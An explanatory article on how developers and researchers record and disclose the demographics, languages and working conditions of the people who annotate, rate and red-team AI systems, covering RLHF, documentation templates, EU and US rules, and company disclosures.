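# Documenting the demographics and cultural background of the people who evaluate AI systems

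## Who evaluates AI systems and what a record of them could say

Evaluators of AI systems are people whose judgments developers use to train a system, test it or decide whether to release it. Some are annotators, who label, rate or compare items under written instructions. Others are red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find faults before others do. An evaluator pool is the group of people whose judgments went into one dataset, one stage of training or one test. It may have three members or well over a thousand.

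Evaluators often judge questions that have no single correct answer. Whether a joke is offensive or a refusal is too cautious depends partly on who is reading, which is why there is interest in recording evaluators' age, nationality, first language, training and other characteristics. For someone outside the company, such a record would be useful mainly because it would help them predict how the system will perform for its deployment population, meaning the people who use the released system or are affected by it.

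### Where human judgment enters

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned in 2022, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the workers as well as the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. A skewed pool of contractors at this stage could change the model's tone and assumptions, including which holidays it mentions, how it addresses an older stranger, and which jurisdiction's law it assumes when someone asks about a lease.

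The contractors also compared answers that the model had produced. These comparisons, called preference data, are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs. If more than one person has ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that scores any output, and finally adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same kind of data without a separate reward model.

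For InstructGPT each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and every pair within the ranking counted as one comparison. The reward model assigns each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that a wide gap in score stands for near-unanimous preference. OpenAI then trained the language model to raise its score, less a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started from.

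An invented example shows how the make-up of a pool affects the scores the formula produces. Suppose one group of annotators prefers answer A nine times in ten and another group only once in ten. If the first group supplies 80% of the comparisons, A wins 74% of them and the best-fitting gap in score is about 1.05 in A's favour. With equal shares the gap is zero. The reward model gives each answer one score and holds no information about who preferred it, so it scores the larger group's preferred answer as better. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor to save money, so different people's views were combined almost entirely in this fit.

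In domains where answers can't be checked automatically, rubrics are now used alongside pairwise comparisons, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A rubric is a list of criteria against which someone scores each answer. It moves part of the judgment to whoever wrote it, perhaps a handful of experts, and an AI judge (a language model standing in for the human evaluator) may then do the scoring. In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers assessed the same 30 legal tasks both ways, using answers that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scores. The researchers set the intended order themselves, and other rubrics might do better, but the gap is large and both methods drew on the same pool of experts. A record of who evaluated an AI system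 should therefore also include the method they used, since that choice can affect the results a good deal.

Annotators also label text as hateful, dangerous or acceptable, and developers use the labels to build safety filters. A skewed pool of annotators could change what a filter blocks and whose speech it allows. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on Nigerian Twitter using average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. A detector trained on posts in US English scored 84.2% on a held-out test set but 0.6% on a random sample of Nigerian tweets. Training on Nigerian data raised the score on the random sample to 34%. Annotator background cannot explain all of the difference, because the American and Nigerian datasets also contain different texts, and hate is so rare in a random sample (about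 0.16% of tweets) that every detector performs poorly. Still, the results suggest that a developer who does all of its labelling in one country risks building a filter that works badly elsewhere.

Red-teamers attack the system. In September 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, some from real use and some from human red-teamers, and found the newer model safer. The failures such a test can find depend on what the attackers think to try and which languages they can write. If nobody in the pool writes Yoruba, the developer will find no failures in Yoruba and may mistake the gap in testing for a good result.

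The last step is rating the finished system. OpenAI used the same team of InstructGPT contractors to produce the training data and to run its main evaluations. Any unusual preference the contractors shared would then raise the model's ratings, when the evaluation should expose it as a fault. Ouyang and colleagues saw this risk and added a second set of labellers who had produced no training data.

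### Attributes that records run together

A description of evaluators can cover several kinds of information. Demographic attributes are recorded characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, education, nationality and country of residence. Cultural background is the languages, norms and values that formed a person, and it is harder to record. Language proficiency and expertise are competences. Working conditions are features of the job, such as pay, time per item, instructions and who checks the work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of research papers on language technology, coded recruitment and qualifications, compensation, and socio-demographics under separate headings, with language proficiency as its own item.

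Researchers often use region or language as a proxy for culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, found that 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Language is a doubtful proxy, because people who read the same language can disagree about what is offensive. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people from several countries labelled the same English posts, and annotators from pairs of culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than randomly drawn groups did.

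A pool's general fluency does not guarantee that each judgment was competent. OpenAI told its contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, yet some used a translation service to assess simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they collected reflect the instructions, the fact that the work was paid, and who the employer was. Two pools with identical demographics could differ on all of these.

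### A Nigerian-born annotator in London

An annotator who grew up in Nigeria, lives in London and rates English answers for users in Lagos counts as Nigerian by country of birth and British by residence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback on language models from 1,500 people, recorded both fields. Its participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but 88% lived in the country where they were born. The 530 who returned for *PRISM-X* (2026) were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Recording only one field is therefore enough for most people but not for migrants, and a recruiter with a British workforce may well turn to migrants when it needs Nigerian judgment.

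Other projects have used different criteria. *HateDay* (2024), a hate-speech dataset built from one day of Twitter, describes its annotators for Nigeria as two women and one man, all Nigerian citizens. The London annotator, who has a Nigerian passport, would fit that description. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether AI judges notice cultural errors, was stricter in four other countries, where it required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the target country and to be proficient in English and the main local language. Under such a rule, someone who left Lagos at twenty would still meet the residence requirement until the age of forty.

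The screening questions in *VideoNorms* (2025) come closer to what is needed. They cover country of birth, years in the current country, earliest language, primary language, and whether the person identifies as monocultural or multicultural. The answers would pick out the London annotator at once. (They had no such work to do in the study itself, where all six annotators had spent their whole lives in the United States or China.)

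Even "grew up in Nigeria" is a coarse description of an annotator. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) note in *AfriHate* that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. An annotator from Kano, in the north, might not flag a remark that a reader in Lagos, in the south, would resent. Tonneau and colleagues addressed such differences by hiring one annotator from each of four large ethnic groups: Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani. "English" is also a coarse label. In their collection, 77% of tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, while some mixed the two. One of their examples tells someone to "stop spewing rubbish, mumu", where *mumu* means "fool". A certificate in English would not show whether an annotator living in London keeps up with such usage.

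For some questions, other factors matter more than an annotator's background. If the system is explaining a tenancy dispute in Lagos, knowledge of local housing law matters more than where the annotator grew up. If annotators are told to apply company policy exactly, their personal reactions should count for less, though perhaps still for something.

Separate fields for place of birth, residence, years in each place, languages and relevant expertise would describe an annotator born in Lagos and living in London fairly well, but one person still could not represent Lagos. *GENDIS* (2026) recruited annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label comments about gender. These annotators had the local knowledge that someone living in London might lack, yet the paper concedes that its small panels cannot fully represent those national contexts.

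### Keeping a record and showing it

Documentation means keeping a record of the evaluators, and disclosure means showing that record to someone outside the developer. A developer can keep a detailed record without disclosing any of it, or disclose it to some people without publishing it.

How much a record can usefully include depends on who will read it. A regulator bound by confidentiality could compare individual entries with test results. A business customer, such as a Nigerian bank buying a chatbot, might only want to know whether anyone who reads Pidgin had tested it. A public version has to be less detailed because some readers might recognise an evaluator in it. Privacy law adds further limits, since ethnicity and religion are among the special categories of data under EU law.

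Developers publish different amounts of detail about their evaluators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI included labeller demographics in an appendix and described the group as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a short passage on crowd workers, whom the company reaches through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage refers to standards for their wellbeing in procurement contracts but gives no numbers, countries or languages. Anthropic or its suppliers may have documented these details without disclosing them publicly, but a reader of the card cannot tell.

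### What the judgments stand for

Whether demographics belong in the record depends on why the developer asks for annotators' judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgment can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's standard to cases that the developer has no time to judge. For example, Coyne says the developer may decide to its own taste whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, among others, and they preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne argues that, on this view, worries about whether the annotator pool is diverse or representative are "simply misplaced".

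That seems right about representation, but background still seems to matter. Tonneau and colleagues also asked annotators to follow strict guidelines and set their own views aside, yet they hired across four ethnic groups. An annotator has to understand a tweet before applying anyone's standard to it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that identity, beliefs and cultural background may have affected their contractors' value judgments. If so, a developer that wants only its own standard applied has a reason to keep demographic records, because they could show where annotators systematically depart from it. But this is quality control, and it gives the public no particular claim to see the results.

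The evidence a record should provide depends on what annotators are judging. When they judge a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the record should establish their expertise. When they judge whether quoting an offensive lyric is acceptable, their answers are evidence of what a community thinks. The pool then works like an opinion poll, so its composition needs to match the community's, and nobody can check the match without demographic data. Coyne adds a case in which people exposed to a harm are better placed to recognise it. There the record should show a wide range of backgrounds, and exact proportions matter less.

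A record has to include the most when annotators have authority, meaning that they settle a question because they represent a population, somewhat as a legislature does. Coyne suggests political controversies as the natural use for this role. The annotators' authority comes from random or representative selection and from the developer's willingness to be bound by the result. Besides the annotators' ages and nationalities, an outsider would need to know how the developer chose them and whether it removed any for disagreeing.

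Real projects seldom fit a single category. Coyne classifies a 2022 DeepMind project as evidence because annotators judged whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice, but the developer had chosen the rules, so extension fits about as well. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) draws an older distinction between prescriptive annotation, which encodes one belief laid down in guidelines, and descriptive annotation, which surveys what individual annotators believe. It also recommends that dataset creators document how they annotated their data. Publishing how annotators were selected and instructed would make it easier to catch what Coyne calls misattribution, where a company credits its annotators with independent judgment while screening them for agreement with its staff.

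### The three links

A record of an AI system's evaluators can help an outsider predict how the system will serve its users only if three things are true, each of which needs separate evidence: the evaluators' backgrounds affect their judgments, those judgments influence the model, and a record of the evaluator pool is enough to predict how the model will serve new users.

The effect of evaluators' backgrounds likely depends on the task. Age or ethnicity, for example, would probably matter more for rating politeness than for finding the part of a passage that answers a question. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports a study designed around this possibility, in which annotators who matched the US population by sex, age and race judged offensiveness, rated politeness, rewrote emails and answered reading-comprehension questions.

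Evaluators' judgments can shape a model for reasons that have little to do with their background. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question that had only one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and that preference reached InstructGPT through the reward model. If they were right, labellers from quite different countries might have produced the same hedging.

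The same paper includes an early, limited test of prediction. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tried to predict the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose data had been used in training. The second set of labellers, whom OpenAI had hired without a screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team, so the model's appeal extended beyond the people who trained it. But OpenAI had found both sets through the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree. An outsider forecasting how the system would do in Lagos would need to know how much users there differ from the contractors, and on which kinds of request.

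## Templates and legal rules that ask for evaluator details

Since 2018 researchers have published several templates for describing the people who label data or rate systems. Some cover annotators' ages, ethnicity and first languages, while others mainly cover how the developer hired them and whether they were paid. Governments have also written documentation rules for AI, but these mostly concern data, with little about the people who judged it.

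### Asking who the annotators are

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement describing where its text came from and whose language it contains. They borrowed the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they study. One heading, "annotator demographic", covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline. It applies to the people who wrote the annotation guidelines as well as to the annotators. Bender and Friedman ask for these details because, they argue, a person's "social address" influences their experience with language, and so how they perceive the text they are labelling.

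The current version of the template is in McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It adds the number of annotators and their proficiency in the language they annotate to the 2018 list. It also includes the dates of the work, because the meaning of demographic categories changes over time, and it lets the community concerned choose the categories. If software produced some of the labels, the developer should describe, as far as possible, the people behind that software's training data. This would be hard for developers who use an AI judge, since few could say who had shaped it.

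McMillan-Major and Bender want readers to be able to check whether a dataset suits the population those readers have in mind. Their case relies on all three links between evaluators' backgrounds and a model's performance for new users. They cite studies to show that background affects judgment but only assert the other two links.

The 2018 paper includes a hypothetical example of how a reader might use a data statement. A hospital in Abuja adopts an American system that looks for disease outbreaks in local tweets. The system performs badly because one component, trained on carefully edited British and American English, discards most of the tweets as "not English". With a data statement for that component, the hospital's staff could have spotted the problem before installing the system. The example is persuasive, but it concerns the people who wrote the training text. A mismatch between annotators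 and users would usually be harder to spot, and its effects would be harder to predict.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) objects to treating crowdworkers as interchangeable. Its template asks whether the developer sought out or screened out particular perspectives, whether it selected annotators by sociodemographic characteristics, and whether those characteristics may have affected the labels. It also asks whether the pool includes people from the communities that a model trained on the data might affect. It requests figures only from developers that already have them ("If you have any aggregated sociodemographic statistics"), so a developer that never collected any can leave the answer blank.

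The emphasis on selection makes sense because relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. Díaz and colleagues describe a project on Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which local people with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from social work graduate students who had trained for the task. A table of ages and ethnicities might not have revealed that difference. In their sample answers about selection for an invented dataset of toxic tweets, the developer recruits people who have experienced online harassment, then removes anyone who fails to label several tweets as toxic when its own researchers considered them unambiguous. Readers can see from this that the developer chose its annotators partly for agreeing with it, which they could not learn from demographic figures alone.

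The Responsible NLP checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, includes a question on whether authors reported "the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population". The guidance under the question is confusing because it recommends a data statement about the "author population", which would normally mean the people who wrote the text. A researcher could follow it and describe the wrong group. Authors may answer "No" if they explain why. Organisers reject a submission without review if it systematically supplies neither the relevant sections nor a justification, and they may do the same if the answers are incorrect or misleading.

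Starting with EMNLP 2025, accepted papers at that conference and later ones in the same family must include their completed checklists as appendices, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Some earlier papers already had theirs attached. Readers of these papers can see any "No" answer and the explanation given for it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting on annotation has improved over time but remains uneven.

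### Asking how they were hired and paid

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a template for documenting any kind of dataset. It includes questions about who took part in collecting the data, such as "students, crowdworkers, contractors", and how much they were paid, but not about their age, language or nationality. The template is meant to help dataset creators communicate with users, and for many datasets, such as temperature readings, the collectors' backgrounds would hardly matter.

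An answer to the datasheet's question can be very short. *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024) reports working with seven people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paying them $0.22 per example. That answers the question completely, but a reader cannot work out an hourly wage from it or tell which country the workers were in. The datasheet for *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset about how people perceive faces, gives more detail. It lists pay of $15 an hour and records that annotators consented to the publication of their age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry. A datasheet can therefore include demographic information, but only if the developer chooses to provide it.

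*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) presents a form, HEDS, meant to help researchers compare and repeat tests in which people assess a language system's output. The form asks how many evaluators took part, how they were recruited and trained, and whether they were experts, were paid or already knew the researchers. Age, gender and location go into an open box for "other characteristics", which covers only what the researchers already know because they selected people on that basis or collected the information during the test. The form doesn't require them to find out more. A separate ethics section asks about personal data and special category data, such as ethnicity.

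*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) divides the question about types of evaluator into four but keeps demographics in the open box. It asks whether evaluators were paid, but not how much. It also tells researchers to leave out of the headcount anyone whose ratings they later excluded. Another question covers exclusion for failing quality checks, so readers should learn that people were excluded, but perhaps not how many or whether they came from one group. This matters if the quality check tests agreement with the researchers.

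HEDS takes time to complete. According to *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022), the second version has 29 questions about the experiment plus 17 for each quality that evaluators rate. A test of fluency, accuracy and politeness would therefore need 80 answers. Early users found most of the form straightforward but a lot of extra work. Shimorina and Belz note that the form mainly benefits whoever does the next study, and they suspect that many researchers will avoid it unless a conference requires it.

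Mandatory data statements are meant to broaden whose language and judgment the field uses, but they could have the opposite effect. Bender and Friedman imagine a conference organisation that starts requiring detailed data statements in 2028. In their scenario, fewer papers come from under-represented regions because organisers reject incomplete statements, and other researchers stop building new datasets because reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier. The second problem seems quite likely with any long form.

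The main differences between the templates are easiest to see side by side.

| Template | Age, gender, ethnicity | Language | Country | Recruitment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements, version 3 (McMillan-Major and Bender) | Suggested fields | First language and proficiency | No separate annotator field | Not among the annotator fields | Not among the annotator fields |
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Type of worker | Amount |
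| CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues) | Group figures, if the developer has them | No separate field | No separate field | Selection criteria and platform | Amount and any standard used |
| HEDS 3.0 (Belz and Thomson) | Open box | Native-speaker requirement, if any | Open box | Method | Whether paid, and in what form |
| Responsible NLP checklist (ACL Rolling Review) | "Basic" characteristics | No separate field | Yes | Method and platform | Amount and whether it was adequate |

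Unlike the others, the checklist connects pay with demographics by asking authors to discuss whether payment was adequate given, for instance, the participants' country of residence. An author therefore has a reason to record where annotators live even if the task is purely factual and their backgrounds don't affect the labels.

### A pool of 60 raters

Suppose a bank in Lagos wants to offer its customers a chatbot. A developer hires 60 people through a supplier in London to compare the chatbot's English answers, and fills in the annotator part of a version 3 data statement.

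| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and role | 60 raters, all comparing pairs of answers |
| Guideline writers | 4 staff, all with English as a first language; other details withheld because the group is small |
| Age | 18–29: 27; 30–44: 24; 45 and over: 9 |
| Gender | Women: 31; men: 27; not disclosed: 2 |
| Race or ethnicity, self-reported | Black African: 22; white: 21; South Asian: 11; other or not disclosed: 6 |
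| Socioeconomic status | Not collected |
| First language | English: 34; Yoruba: 9; Igbo: 5; Hausa: 0; other: 12 |
| Proficiency | All passed a written English test; nobody tested their Nigerian Pidgin |
| Relevant training | Two-hour session on the guidelines; 6 have worked in banking |
| Dates | March and April 2026 |

The bank learns from this that no rater has Hausa as a first language, nobody checked whether the raters could read Pidgin, and only nine are 45 or over. If many of the bank's customers write in Pidgin, it has a good reason to commission its own test before launch. McMillan-Major and Bender tell developers to state explicitly when information is missing, and the bank knows from the entry on socioeconomic status that it cannot assume the pool includes people on low incomes.

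The bank still does not know how many of the raters grew up in Nigeria. The form has no separate field for country of birth or residence, so the nine Yoruba speakers could have arrived in London last year or lived there since childhood. The developer could add these details to its description, but may not think to without a separate field for them.

The totals also don't show how characteristics combine. In a pool of 60 raters with 31 women and 22 Black African raters, the number of Black African women could be anywhere from 0 to 22. The guide advises developers to report demographics for the whole dataset rather than attach them to individuals, which protects raters' privacy but doesn't reveal the overlap. A table of combinations would show it, but some of the groups would be very small.

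A headcount can also mislead readers about whose judgments matter most. Suppose the raters made 12,000 comparisons, and the 14 people with Yoruba or Igbo as a first language made 50 each. They are 23% of the pool but supplied under 6% of the comparisons. If the developer trains on every comparison equally, their share of the comparisons is the relevant figure. None of the five templates has an obvious place to record that share.

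Finally, the bank cannot tell whether the groups disagreed. If the Yoruba and Igbo speakers preferred the same answers as everyone else, their small share would do little harm. CrowdWorkSheets includes questions about whether the developer analysed patterns of disagreement and how individual responses relate to the final labels. The developer's answers would also show how it chose the 60. If the bank could request only one extra document, a completed CrowdWorkSheets would probably be the best choice.

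### Gaps in real forms

Developers often lack the information because someone else hired the annotators. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for an existing collection of hateful tweets, with help from the researcher who had built it. It gives the ages, ethnicities, native languages, class backgrounds and other details of 16 expert annotators. For the other 1,065, who were crowdworkers recruited through a platform, they had only the country of residence. In a second example, a professional company had produced the first transcripts of interviews about the Rwanda tribunal, and they had no information about the transcribers.

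McMillan-Major and Bender suggest that developers without self-reported data should estimate it from studies of a larger relevant population, such as a survey of Wikipedia editors, instead of guessing people's gender from their names. Estimating is better than guessing but still a poor option, because a platform's average worker may differ a good deal from the people who accept a particular task. Readers therefore need to know when a figure is an estimate, and the guide asks developers to say so.

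A large company with more control over its suppliers can still end up with gaps. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) answered the CrowdWorkSheets questions for a Sony dataset of images of people. Sony asked its suppliers for annotators of varied ages, pronouns and ancestry at every stage of the work, then accepted a "best effort" when this proved impractical. Crowdworkers had to provide demographic information to take part, but the suppliers' own employees could decline. Hutiri and Hoag report that suppliers had to pay at least the legal minimum wage where each annotator lived, but they give no amounts.

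In the sheet, Hutiri and Hoag also explain how Sony counted people. An annotator who chose neither "she" nor "he", or who chose both, added half a person to each of those two groups. Someone who selected the Americas without specifying a part of it, and also selected two parts of Asia, added one-sixth to each of six regional totals. This explanation is valuable because readers could otherwise easily mistake the totals for headcounts, and wouldn't know that people who chose neither pronoun were split between the other two groups.

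### Official rules

The official text that comes closest to asking about evaluators is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to aim at, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Under Measure 2.2, evaluations involving human subjects should meet applicable requirements, including protections for those subjects, and be "representative of the relevant population". Representativeness is hard to check without knowing something about who took part, so the measure implicitly covers evaluators' demographics. But it names no attributes, leaves the organisation to decide which population is relevant, and does not require it to publish anything. "Human subjects" also fits volunteers in a user study better than contractors who label data, so a company might argue that the measure doesn't cover its annotators.

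NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is more direct about red-teamers. It connects the quality of their work to their background and expertise, and recommends demographically diverse teams to find flaws in the different settings where people will use a system. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Measure 2.2 mentions none of these, so the advice on diverse teams seems more vulnerable to such a revision.

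The EU's AI Act is binding, but its data rules do not extend to annotators' backgrounds. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must manage their training, validation and testing data properly, including how it is annotated and labelled. The data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on, who in this example are the applicants. The article has no matching requirement for the recruiters who labelled old CVs as strong or weak, even though the system learns from their opinions. A provider must examine its data for possible bias and might decide to look at the recruiters' backgrounds for that reason, but the article does not require it to do so.

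Annex IV of the Act sets out the technical documentation for the same systems, including the origin and main characteristics of the data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures. It seems that a provider could cover the labelling procedures by describing its instructions and quality checks, without describing the labellers. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities and does not have to publish it.

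The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal included no new duty to describe annotators. The deadlines in force are in the current consolidated text of the Act.

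Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. The duty began to apply that August, with two extra years for models already on the market, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The template covers every stage of training, including the later stages that use human preferences, and organises the information by source: public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. This suits a publisher who wants to know whether a company trained on its articles, but the template has no field for the demographics of the people who ranked the model's answers.

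Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the dates of collection, and whether they contain personal information. It counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data. For labelled datasets, developers must describe the types of label, but they could write "rankings of model outputs" without disclosing how many people made the rankings, which languages they spoke or where they lived. The company xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing among other things that it exposes trade secrets.

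## What developers, datasets and papers actually report

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published some information about the backgrounds of the people who judged their models. The system cards that companies now release with new models tend to include less about evaluators. A few research datasets record evaluators' backgrounds in detail, but most academic papers leave out annotators' ages, genders and nationalities.

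### Company disclosures in 2022

OpenAI sent its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Ouyang and colleagues reported their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and 5% each Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. These percentages fit 18 people, with four contractors in each 22% group, so one respondent probably skipped the question.

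The figures leave out more than half the team. If there were exactly 40 contractors, 22 of them gave no nationality, and the true share of Americans could be anywhere from 7.5% to 62.5%. Because the survey was anonymous, it also can't be used to work out how many comparisons contractors of each nationality supplied.

Ouyang and colleagues summarised the contractors as coming mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. That summary omits the fact that about a fifth of the 19 respondents were Bangladeshi. Ten respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, but only four gave a nationality from that region, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose the label too.

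Anthropic's red-team survey was larger but had the same weakness. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described 324 red-teamers based in the United States, mostly recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only 115 completed the demographic survey, and about 82% of those were white. About 50 of the red-teamers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so a reader would need to know how many of those 50 answered the survey before using it to describe who made the attacks.

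For its preference data, Anthropic again used workers in the United States. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not remove workers for disagreeing with the company's researchers. When they checked afterwards, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. OpenAI had screened its applicants for such agreement, so the two companies' pools differed in a way that a table of ages and nationalities would not show.

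In *LaMDA*, Google's paper on the early chatbot model of that name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their crowdworkers might not reflect the system's users, because people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. They suggested recruiting more broadly or correcting for the difference statistically. This helpfully compared the evaluators with the product's intended users, a comparison the other companies' tables left to readers.

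### Recent system cards

Later company documents contain more about red-teamers than about raters. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. That suggests a much wider search for failures than Anthropic's American pool could have managed in 2022. However, a customer in Lagos would need a list of the languages to know whether the search covered Yoruba or Hausa.

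A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported more than 400 external testers and experts. It identifies some of them by professional background. Experience in security work is probably more relevant than age or nationality when testing whether a model would help someone plan an attack. Neither card has a demographic table like the one for InstructGPT. The GPT-5 card's description of the training data refers to the people who wrote and rated training examples only as "human trainers", alongside users and researchers.

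Anthropic also now reports less about its evaluators. Its 2022 red-teaming paper included respondents' gender, age and ethnicity, but its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives no such details about crowd workers. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report at all for Llama 4, and Google was significantly late with the model card and report for Gemini 2.5.

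Judging by these documents, disclosure about raters has shrunk since 2022. Disclosure about red-teamers is more mixed, since the cards now give larger totals and sometimes languages or professions, but little about who did how much of the work. The comparison is not entirely fair, because InstructGPT was a research project with a team small enough to survey easily. A company that now buys ratings from several suppliers would find the same survey much harder to organise, but it would also have far more reason to do one because many more people use its models.

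OpenAI published detailed background information on the participants in one project, its collective alignment exercise of August 2025. It asked just over 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The released data included participants' age, gender, education and country of residence, which shows that the company can collect and publish such information when it plans to from the start. However, the release does not describe the contractors whose ratings trained OpenAI's models.

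### Datasets designed to record background

Two large preference datasets include information about annotators' backgrounds by design. PRISM's 1,500 participants filled in a survey before holding 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The survey covered age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and English proficiency, and had the separate fields for birth and residence described earlier. A code links each person's survey to their ratings, so a reader can count how many ratings came from, say, women over 55, and check whether a few participants supplied most of a group's ratings.

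PRISM covers many countries, but most have too few participants to divide further by age or religion. An even split would have put about 39 participants in each country of residence, but the project recruited extra people in the United Kingdom and the United States so that those samples would match the national populations. The other countries therefore average fewer than 39.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons by about 3,200 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants could work in English or in their country's main language. The recorded attributes include age, gender, education and political leaning. The dataset averages about 640 people per country, enough for a researcher to compare younger and older Brazilians with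 some confidence. It includes nobody from Africa, so it would not directly help a bank in Lagos.

Neither dataset records who shaped a particular product. A developer that trains on Community Alignment could list the dataset's annotators among its raters, but would still have to describe everyone else whose ratings it used. The dataset also doesn't show who rated Llama 4.

### An audit of 1,603 papers

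The evidence on disclosure is much better for academic research. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked at papers published between 2018 and 2025 in six leading venues for language technology. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 keywords, such as "human evaluation", found 1,995 candidates, and kept the 1,603 with annotation that they could analyse. Those papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, which the researchers counted separately because one paper might use students to build a dataset and crowdworkers to rate a model's answers, but describe only one group properly.

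Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, extracted the information. To test it, the researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand and resolved their disagreements through discussion. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders had matched each other (79.2%). Agreement was highest on simple questions, at 96.9% for whether a paper gave annotators' ages and the same for gender. It was only 59.4% for recruitment and 53.1% for expertise, partly because papers describe these vaguely. The age and gender figures are therefore more trustworthy.

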